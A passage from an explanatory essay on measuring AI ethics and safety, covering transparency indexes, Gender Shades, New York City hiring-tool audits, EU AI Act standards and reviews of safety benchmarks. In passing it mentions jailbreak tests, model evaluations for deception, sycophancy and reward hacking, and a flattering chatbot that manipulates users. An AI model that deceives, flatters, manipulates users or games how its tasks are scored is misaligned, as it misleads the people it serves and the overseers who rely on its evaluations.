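To find out whether a safety score predicts harm, researchers would need an outcome measured outside the benchmark, like the Texas students' earnings. For a refusal benchmark, this might be a record of what people obtained from each model after its release and what they did with it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that about ten well-chosen questions can reproduce the scores of several full benchmarks at 1% to 3% of the cost, but they add that reproducing a score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Similarly, a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench means that they rank models in much the same order,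 but the top-ranked models may not do less harm.

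## Observation in use: transparency scores and published bias audits

Researchers have followed AI developers, sellers of face-analysis software and employers in New York City to see what they fixed, disclosed or withheld once somebody published a score, because comparing benchmarks with each other doesn't show this.

Transparency was the most common of the published principles. The documents used the word both for explaining how a system reaches a result and for disclosing how a company builds and runs it. The two are now measured separately. Engineers score individual explanations, and outside researchers score companies against a checklist.

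### Scoring an explanation

Suppose the fictional bank's model estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses the loan. A second program lists a low income and a short time in the current job as the main reasons. This explanation could be wrong about what the model did, even though it sounds sensible.

A common check is to remove the facts that the explanation mentions and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues, who built a 2020 benchmark called ERASER for explanations of language software, named the resulting drop comprehensiveness:

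comprehensiveness = probability with all the facts − probability without the facts in the explanation.

If the estimate falls from 80% to 35% without income and job length, the score is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. A rival explanation based on the applicant's postcode scores only 0.02, because removing the postcode lowers the estimate to 78%. The first explanation is more faithful to the model.

The model may not have been trained on any applications without an income, so the engineer has to replace a removed income with another value, perhaps the average, and the choice of value can change the score. Removing more facts also tends to change the estimate more, so an explanation that lists thirty facts will usually score higher than one that lists two, though most applicants would rather read the shorter one.

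The formula doesn't include the applicant, so the score stays at 0.45 even if the applicant can't understand the letter, or if the bank recorded the wrong income and nobody will correct it. A reason the applicant can act on, such as a large overdraft, can score the same as one they can't change, such as their age. Researchers can test understanding by showing people explanations and asking them to predict the model's next decision. This costs more, and the result depends on whom they recruit. It also doesn't test whether applicants can appeal, and someone who predicts the model perfectly may have no way to do so.

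### Scoring a company's disclosures

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) scored ten developers of foundation models, general-purpose models that other companies build products on. They wanted to bring data to a muddled debate and encourage developers to disclose more. They drew up 100 yes-or-no indicators from research on AI transparency and gave each company one point for every indicator it satisfied.

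The third edition is Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (data, computing power, labour), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it and what the company does about problems. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then object or supply more information, and scores rose by about ten points on average.

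| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' own reports for 7, researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

A total like this obscures important differences because every indicator counts the same. All 13 companies in the 2025 edition got the point for publishing their terms of use. None got the point for disclosing how far their training data overlapped with the tests they reported, which matters much more for interpreting a benchmark score. Midjourney and xAI both scored 14 and received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators, so only eight of each company's points came from the same indicators.

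A developer also gets the point for disclosing information regardless of its content, so a published risk evaluation counts whether the results are reassuring or alarming. In 2025 a company could get a point for stating that it lacked a piece of information and naming who had it. Writer scored 100% and IBM 80% on usage data, and both had said that they lack key information about how their business customers use their models. Saying so is honest and useful, but someone who sees "100%" would probably expect usage figures.

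### Why the scores rose and fell

The method changed each time, which makes the sharp rise and later fall in the averages hard to interpret. In 2024 the indicators stayed the same, but companies wrote their own reports and could include unpublished information. On average, each company disclosed something new for 16.6 indicators. Some of this was easy to disclose, such as a statement that a company had not used human labour to create training data. Other companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index drives improvement "in tandem with other interventions", which seems fair. The new information appeared in reports that the companies wrote for the index, so the scoring clearly had some effect.

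In 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and revised the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for.

Fewer companies took part, too. The reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those that companies wrote. This may be because outsiders can't find private information, or because companies that decline to take part are more secretive anyway. Wan and colleagues compared the groups on six indicators that depend on something public, such as downloadable model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the overall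 one, so not writing a report probably lowered a company's score in itself.

The 17-point fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much openness declined, but some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power, but then stopped naming one. Seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower, while Writer rose from 56 to 72 and IBM from 64 to 95.

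IBM's customers might explain its score as much as the index does. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which came second and third. Business customers take on some of a model's risks and have reason to ask what is in it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

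### Seeing a system and holding it to account

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten reasons to doubt the ideal behind any such index, the common assumption that people who can see a system can know how it works and govern it. Disclosure does little if nobody has the power to act on it. It can expose vulnerable people to harm, and a company can bury the important facts among many trivial ones. Disclosure also burdens individuals, who must find the information, understand it and respond.

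Readers can see a published figure without learning much from it. Meta reported the greenhouse gas emissions from training Llama 4 as 1,999 tons by one method, which reflects the electricity grids where the computers ran, and as zero by another, which accounts for the clean energy Meta bought. A reader needs to know something about carbon accounting to decide which figure answers their question, and can't do much about either. Similarly, a point awarded for publishing a whistleblower policy doesn't show what happens to an employee who uses it.

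The index doesn't claim that disclosure is enough. It calls transparency an instrumental good, valuable for what people can do with it, and aims to help regulators, journalists, investors and customers who have some power. Its best argument is that a repeated, public record makes backsliding visible. Without the 2024 reports, it would have been much harder to notice that AI21 Labs and OpenAI had withdrawn information.

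The index also seems to have led some companies to disclose more. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their security measures, some for the first time because of the index. The samples differ, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

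Companies also give reasons for withholding information. Google argues that publishing its computing figures alongside details of its data and architecture could reveal trade secrets and help attackers. Companies generally get the point on the index if a contract forbids them to disclose something, but Google got no points for this argument, so a low score may reflect caution as well as evasion. Ananny and Crawford's argument is a good reason not to treat a score of 95 as proof of accountability, but not a reason to stop keeping the record.

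### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

A published score has a more direct effect when it exposes a defect that a company can fix. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, the maker of Face++. The software had to guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The test set contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

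The main innovation of Gender Shades was to report errors by skin type and sex together. Suppose 5% of the faces in a test belong to darker-skinned women, and the software gets 35% of those wrong and 1% of all the others. Its overall error rate is only 2.7%. In Gender Shades, error rates for lighter-skinned men were no more than 1%, as Buolamwini later wrote in *Time*, while those for darker-skinned women reached about 35%.

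In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women. The first-audit figures come from The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*. The later figures for the three original companies are the first-audit figures minus the improvements given in *The unseen Black faces of AI algorithms*.

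| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | about 35% | about 17% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three original companies had released new versions within seven months. Overall accuracy improved, with the largest gains for darker-skinned women, for whom the first audit had found the most errors.

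Amazon and Kairos provide a rough comparison for separating the effect of the metric from the effect of publicity. The method had been public for months, and both companies could have tested their own products by skin type and sex, but their error rates were still high. This suggests that having a good metric available was not enough, and that naming companies mattered. A profile of Deborah Raji in Innovators Under 35 reports that the story made a headline in the *New York Times*, and that Raji learned from interviews at the three companies how the audit had changed the way they trained their systems.

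The comparison has weaknesses. The first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos, so they may have improved too, from even higher error rates. IBM's remaining error rate was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's, so being named didn't lead every company to fix its system equally well. Still, the timing and the interviews strongly suggest that the audit had some effect.

A newspaper story saying that face software is biased would have put pressure on the companies, but their engineers needed the breakdown by group to know where to make repairs.

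The second audit used the same official portraits as the first. These are clear and well lit, so an error rate of 1.5% may not hold for a blurred image from a street camera. The error rate also doesn't measure whether the software should be doing the task. Someone might object to sorting everybody into two genders by appearance, or to any police use of face analysis, and greater accuracy wouldn't resolve either objection. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering guesses about gender, age and emotion. Its product had already done very well on the test by then, so the error rate alone would not have been a reason to withdraw the gender guess.

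### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make this kind of publicity routine. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, as in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it publishes the figure.

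Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, an audit measures the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer uses a much higher cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's, but the published ratio is still 1.

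The law also leaves much to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the auditor or a standards body must decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven had published both.

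The researchers couldn't tell whether the other employers had broken the law. The law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. Two firms could use the same software, and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight would have to publish an audit. A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one that it considers exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

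Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. There are signs that employers published selectively, although they may have been using fair tools. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with two low ratios and removed it before the study began. Publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a company's lawyers may well consider a city fine of up to $1,500 a day the smaller risk.

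### What the audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found that 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference from the earlier study comes from counting audits instead of ratios. Reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports that size will contain at least one.

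The quality of the data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the audit left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x).

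A published ratio of 0.9 is much less reassuring than it looks when some applicants' demographic data is missing. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 black applicants and half of white applicants, which gives that ratio. If another 30 applicants didn't state their race, the black selection rate could be anywhere from 35% to 58%, and the ratio from 0.69 to 1.15. By the same reasoning, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. These bounds assume that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

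The law lets auditors use artificial test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor had produced the scores with a random number generator. A test like this provides no information about the hiring tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, even though the law's definition rules this out by comparing every group with the highest one. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so an audit on a company's website may contain little or no data about that company's own applicants.

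### Enforcement and its limits

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

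The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement of the laws the department administers. Better staffing would help with badly made audits but would do less about employers who decide that the law doesn't cover them, since complainants rarely know how much weight an employer gives to a score.

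The impact ratio is a crude metric, but the law has revealed so little mainly because employers control the process. In New York, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the result. In Gender Shades, outsiders chose the companies, ran the test and published the results without needing the companies' approval. A more sophisticated fairness metric would leave the same gaps if employers could still withhold their worst figures. Wright and colleagues recommend defining the covered tools by their purpose, so that any system that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, and collecting the audits in one public place.

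They also see some benefit in the current law. Having to commission an audit makes employers ask what their software does, and one employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether this made its hiring fairer. The law doesn't require an audit of human recruiters, so there is no published ratio to compare with the software's.

### Benchmarks and standards under the EU AI Act

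The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, relies on measurement much more broadly. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, a subject on which companies have scored badly in every edition of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 indicators with the EU's template for the summary and expect scores to rise as a result. If scores do rise, the law will deserve most of the credit.

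For high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness (the ability to keep working properly despite errors or unexpected conditions). The Act doesn't define the appropriate level. It requires the European Commission to work with measurement specialists to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use.

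Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, which concerns a company's procedures rather than how well its system performs. The following month, partly because the standards were not ready, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

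A standard on accuracy is hard to write for the same reason that the Act does not set a number. A figure acceptable for a tool that sorts job applications could be dangerous in a medical device. A standard could instead specify how to choose a metric, test a system and record the result, and let each provider decide the acceptable level. This approach would suit very different products, but it would give providers some of the discretion that New York gave employers, and regulators would need the staff and expertise to challenge a poor choice.

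## Literature counts: which principles and risks are measured

Companies and regulators looking for a metric often start with the ones researchers have already published. Several teams have searched the literature and counted these metrics. They found hundreds for some principles and almost none for others, but a low count doesn't always mean that people have neglected the principle.

### Measures for each ethical principle

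Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, looked for measures of whether an AI system follows any of the eleven principles listed by Jobin and colleagues. (Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks has almost the same title.) They searched two large collections of computing research for peer-reviewed papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, and added papers from citations and expert suggestions until February 2024. At least two people screened each title and abstract. The team kept 257 papers, which contained 791 measures.

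| Principle | Measures | Share of 791 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% |
| The other seven together | 79 | 10.0% |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because 23 measures count towards more than one principle.)

A principle's popularity in the published guidelines doesn't explain its place in this table. Responsibility appeared in 60 of the 84 guidelines and trust in only 28, yet trust has more measures than responsibility and six other principles combined.

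The team also recorded which part of the system each measure assessed. About 57% assessed the model, 43% its output, 25% how people interact with the output, and 16% the data. Some measures covered several parts. Measuring only the model or its output can miss harm that arises from how the parts interact. Suppose a hiring tool scores men and women equally, but recruiters overrule its high scores more often when the applicant is a woman. A measure of the tool's output would miss this. Rismani and her co-authors found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced.

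Only 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers presenting those measures discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Without a threshold, a developer can see that a privacy-risk score has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 but can't tell whether the rise is a reason to delay a release.

The coding involved a good deal of judgement. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures separately and compared their answers, then coded the rest together, with the lead author handling most of them. The early end date is a bigger limitation, because the review mostly covers systems built for a particular use and misses nearly all the work on general-purpose chatbots since 2023.

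This makes at least one result misleading. Non-maleficence, the principle of avoiding harm, is among the seven principles with few measures, although Jobin and colleagues included safety and security under it, and researchers have published hundreds of safety tests. Many of these tests appeared too late for the search, and their creators usually describe them as tests of safety without mentioning non-maleficence.

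### Safety benchmarks

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks. It defines AI safety broadly, as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so its sample includes benchmarks for bias and toxicity. It sorts the benchmarks by whether people are watching for a risk and whether they understand it.

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Example of what they test |
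|---|---|---|
| Anticipated and understood | 170 | Responses to a fixed list of known jailbreaks |
| Anticipated but not well understood | 33 | Searches for new kinds of jailbreak |
| Understood in other research but rarely treated as a safety risk | 5 | Performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Unplanned behaviour when several AI agents interact |

Yu and colleagues see the 170 as a sign of blind spots. They are partly right, but a benchmark has to specify what it tests, so it can't include a risk that nobody has thought of. Comparing the 170 with the 33 is more useful, because a developer can search for new versions of a known problem without knowing in advance what they will look like. The two exceptions in the last row show that exploratory tests can sometimes go beyond known problems. In one, researchers had language models write large numbers of test questions,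 and the answers revealed behaviour the researchers had not predicted.

The scoring is a clearer weakness. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only metric is a pass or fail rate, so a mild insult and instructions for making a nerve agent can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Of these, 14 justify the levels, for example with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on their creators' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

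Most of the tests are also far simpler than ordinary use. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model gets a single message and gives a single answer. Almost all the benchmarks (94%) include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand, so they describe their counts as indicative trends.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see whether their creators had defined what they were measuring and supported the claim that they had measured it. The team began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with a language model cut them to 522, which the reviewers read to choose the final sample.

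About 22% of the papers gave no definition, 37% gave a contested one and 41% gave a widely accepted one. A missing definition is a more serious fault than a contested one, because readers can't object to a definition they haven't been given.

The 53% figure for validity reflects a fairly generous standard, since a paper could qualify by arguing that its tasks resembled real work. Only 35% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure something similar, the kind of comparison that revealed the weak agreement among bias tests.

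These percentages should be applied to ethics with some caution. Only 8% of the benchmarks, or about 36, concerned alignment. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often when two of them coded the same 46 papers, with agreement averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

A refusal benchmark usually reports a rate for each category of harmful request, whether people make such requests every minute or once a year. Yu and colleagues show how to put the frequency back:

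expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages in that category.

They took refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million real messages to chatbots. These are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real messages | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 0.194 × 0.0593 = 0.0115 |
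| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 0.152 × 0.0079 = 0.0012 |

For 10,000 real messages, the formula predicts about 115 requests for sexual content that the model doesn't refuse, compared with 12 for violence and extremism, even though the two refusal rates are similar.

Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, because the weighting multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it isn't true of a total across categories. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, on self-harm, hate, and violence and extremism, but less often on sexual content. Its average refusal rate over the four categories was 85%, against 83% for Llama. The ranking reverses if we add up the expected frequencies, which gives Opus 200 unrefused requests in 10,000 messages and Llama 137.

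The order changes because sexual content carries 86% of the weight and self-harm less than 1%. A model that complied with every self-harm request would add only five failures per 10,000 messages, though one of those answers could contribute to a death. The weighting accounts for how often failures would occur but not how serious they would be. If someone judged a failure on violence or extremism to be ten times as serious as one on sexual content, the two categories would count about equally for Haiku. At a hundred times, violence and extremism would dominate. Data on how often people make each request can't determine which multiplier is right.

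The estimate has other limits. WildChat's users may not resemble other chatbot users, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The formula also assumes that real requests are like the benchmark's prompts. If many of the real messages about sex ask for harmless fiction, answering those requests isn't a safety failure.

To include severity, Yu and colleagues worked through a rough example on copyright. In their benchmark data, GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time when a jailbreak asked for protected text. They multiplied this by the share of messages that use jailbreaks (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%), the 3.65 million messages that a medium-sized platform might receive in a year, and typical damages of $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000 and intend only as an illustration. The estimate puts severity on a scale that people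 understand, but it measures what a company might have to pay, so a harm for which victims rarely sue would look minor.

A newer study tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and weighted the results by severity and estimated use. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the required standard 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the calculation assigned 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. That estimate could help a health agency decide which company to contact first, but it would be a poor guide for a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

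### Which safety tests developers report

Developers may not use a benchmark after it is published. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) collected 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They started with 44 that they knew of, asked other researchers for suggestions, and then followed references. They also examined the release documents for the 50 highest-ranked models on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. These models came from 29 releases.

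Developers used only 14 open safety datasets across all 29 releases, and six of those appeared just once. They reported no safety results for 13 releases. Eleven of the other 16 relied at least partly on undisclosed data. Developers used TruthfulQA most often, in eight releases, followed by BBQ, the usual bias test, in six. They often presented TruthfulQA as a test of capability, which fits Ren and colleagues' finding that its scores closely track capability.

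Comparing 14 with 144 is a little unfair, because Röttger and colleagues included datasets published up to December 2024, and developers could not have used the newest ones by July. Many datasets also have narrow purposes, and no developer needs all of them. The undisclosed data are a bigger concern, because outsiders can't inspect the questions or test rival models on them.

Shared tests were still rare for the next generation of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, tabulates results for seven leading models from 2025 on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI. Most of the 63 possible results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two results. By contrast, developers reported results on the standard capability tests for almost all the models.

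Developers do publish other safety results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation for GPT-5 that covers deception, sycophancy, biological risks and attacks by outside testers, and documentation for Claude 4.5 that includes reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). These evaluations may test current models better than an old multiple-choice dataset does, but readers can't easily compare companies that each use their own. Smaller releases often have much less documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that fewer than half of 100 sampled model cards (the documents that accompany models) covered many of the safety-critical topics. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the safety sections for downloadable models often warn of harmful content without explaining how anyone tested for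 it.

Outside evaluations fill some of the gaps in companies' own documents. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists results for six models on five public tests. Every model scored at least 0.92 out of 1 on four of the tests, but scores on HarmBench, the refusal test, ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5. A buyer with only the companies' documents would probably have missed that difference.

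*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' and outsiders' evaluations on a larger scale. It scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject. Those studies were therefore unlikely to score zero, while a release report got a zero for every subject it left out.

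### When a low count means neglect

These counts are weak evidence that people care about fairness and neglect dignity or sustainability, partly because disagreement over what a principle means increases the number of measures. Fairness has 367 measures in Rismani and her co-authors' sample, and the long dispute over its meaning is one reason. Sustainability has about 17. Most of them estimate energy use or emissions for the whole system, and people who agree on what quantity to measure don't need hundreds of ways to measure it.

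A principle may also have few metrics because people pursue it by other means. Responsibility is the best example. The *AI Index Report 2026* treats accountability as a matter of governance, which includes naming someone who answers for a system and setting up procedures to investigate failures and compensate victims. A company can do all of this without a responsibility score. Rismani and her co-authors note that researchers use qualitative impact assessments to study effects on the people concerned, but their review counted only measures.

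Some evidence suggests that this other work is growing. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. A low count therefore may not mean inactivity, though a written policy is weak evidence that anyone is accountable.

Other principles are hard to measure. Among the 791 measures, all those for dignity, solidarity and autonomy concern people's interaction with a system, and researchers often have to rely on what people report about themselves. One scale measures whether users feel that an AI system treats them as less than fully human. This is useful, but a flattering chatbot could score well while manipulating its users, and someone can feel insulted by a fair decision. More research might improve the questions and still not allow a benchmark to rank systems on dignity.

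The difficulty of measurement can also depend on the kind of system. Reuel and colleagues attribute the thin reporting on privacy to a lack of reliable methods, yet the other review includes 112 privacy measures. Both findings can hold because nearly two thirds of those measures assess data, for instance by checking how many people in a dataset share the same recorded characteristics. Such measures are of limited help to a developer who wants to know what a chatbot trained on much of the internet might reveal.

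Reuel and colleagues' interviews with ten people from model developers help distinguish what developers find hard to measure from what they choose not to report. Environmental costs are the clearest case of choice. Developers' reports averaged between 1.4 and 2.3 out of 3 on these costs in the last three quarters of 2022, but below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The mix of companies changed, but reporting also declined across successive releases from the same company. Developers still knew how to measure electricity use, but one interviewee said that "the environment has become a touchy subject" and that companies don't want to look bad.

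Developers can also neglect a principle that has plenty of metrics. Researchers have created more measures for fairness than for any other principle, but developers' reporting on bias has declined. Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for its early Llama models but made only vague statements about bias for the most recent release studied. Another interviewee said of bias, "it's something we downplay", and blamed the political climate. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this attitude is, but they show that a shortage of metrics isn't the only obstacle.

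The working conditions of people who label data and moderate content come closest to simple neglect. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned them, and outside evaluators covered them very little. Interviewees described the subject as overlooked, but also as hard to measure and dependent on information that only developers have. These problems reinforce each other, since outsiders can't develop good measures without the data and developers face little pressure to release it. Companies could publish some of the missing facts without a better metric, such as how many workers they used, in which countries and for which tasks.

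## Studies of the research field: whether benchmarks narrow safety work

Benchmarks may also change what researchers study. Some critics say that a well-known test draws people, money and training effort towards whatever it scores, so the parts of a principle it leaves out get less attention than they would have had without the test.

Suppose six researchers on a safety team are trying to make a model refuse more harmful requests, and four are interviewing people who asked the model for help in a crisis. After someone publishes a ranking of models by refusal rate, the team moves two interviewers to the refusal project. The ranking narrowed the team's work if it caused the move, but not if the interviews were about to lose their funding anyway. If the ranking instead attracted six new people to work on refusals while all four interviewers carried on, the share of effort going to interviews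 would fall from 40% to 25%.

A convincing study would have to estimate what researchers would have done without the benchmark. Most studies of the field measure something easier, such as which datasets researchers use or what they say they value.

### Tests that stand for a whole field

Raji and colleagues examined ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, both of which researchers treat as measures of general ability. The leader of the ImageNet project described it as an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", but 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators started with 30 proposals from colleagues and kept eight or nine, partly for practical reasons such as licensing and file formats. The tasks they kept don't properly test whether a model can handle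 negation.

These gaps matter more because the name GLUE, short for "General Language Understanding Evaluation", presents a handful of sentence exercises as a test of general understanding. A researcher who works on negation can therefore seem to be working on a side issue, even though understanding English requires understanding "not". In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

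Chess, an older example, was a favourite test of machine intelligence in the 1960s, and the best way to win was to search through long sequences of possible moves. Raji and colleagues cite historical research showing that search methods came to dominate the field while other problems and approaches suffered.

Sponsors have also created tests to steer research. Between 1993 and 1998 the American government spent more than $6.5 million on its face recognition challenge because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. The challenge is good evidence that a test can attract researchers to a subject, since that was its purpose. But the department wanted face recognition before the benchmark existed, so the benchmark was partly a result of the research agenda.

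### Concentration on a few datasets

If popular tests draw researchers in, a few datasets should account for much of the work. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) checked this using Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and judging the sentiment of a text. These papers used 2,063 datasets 49,008 times.

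The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a task has n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average, then

G = ΣᵢΣⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄).

They multiplied the result by n ÷ (n − 1) to correct for small samples. A score of 0 means researchers use every dataset equally often, and 1 means they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each. The formula gives 0.45, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

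The median task in 2020 also scored 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.11 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language processing, the area closest to today's chatbot tests.

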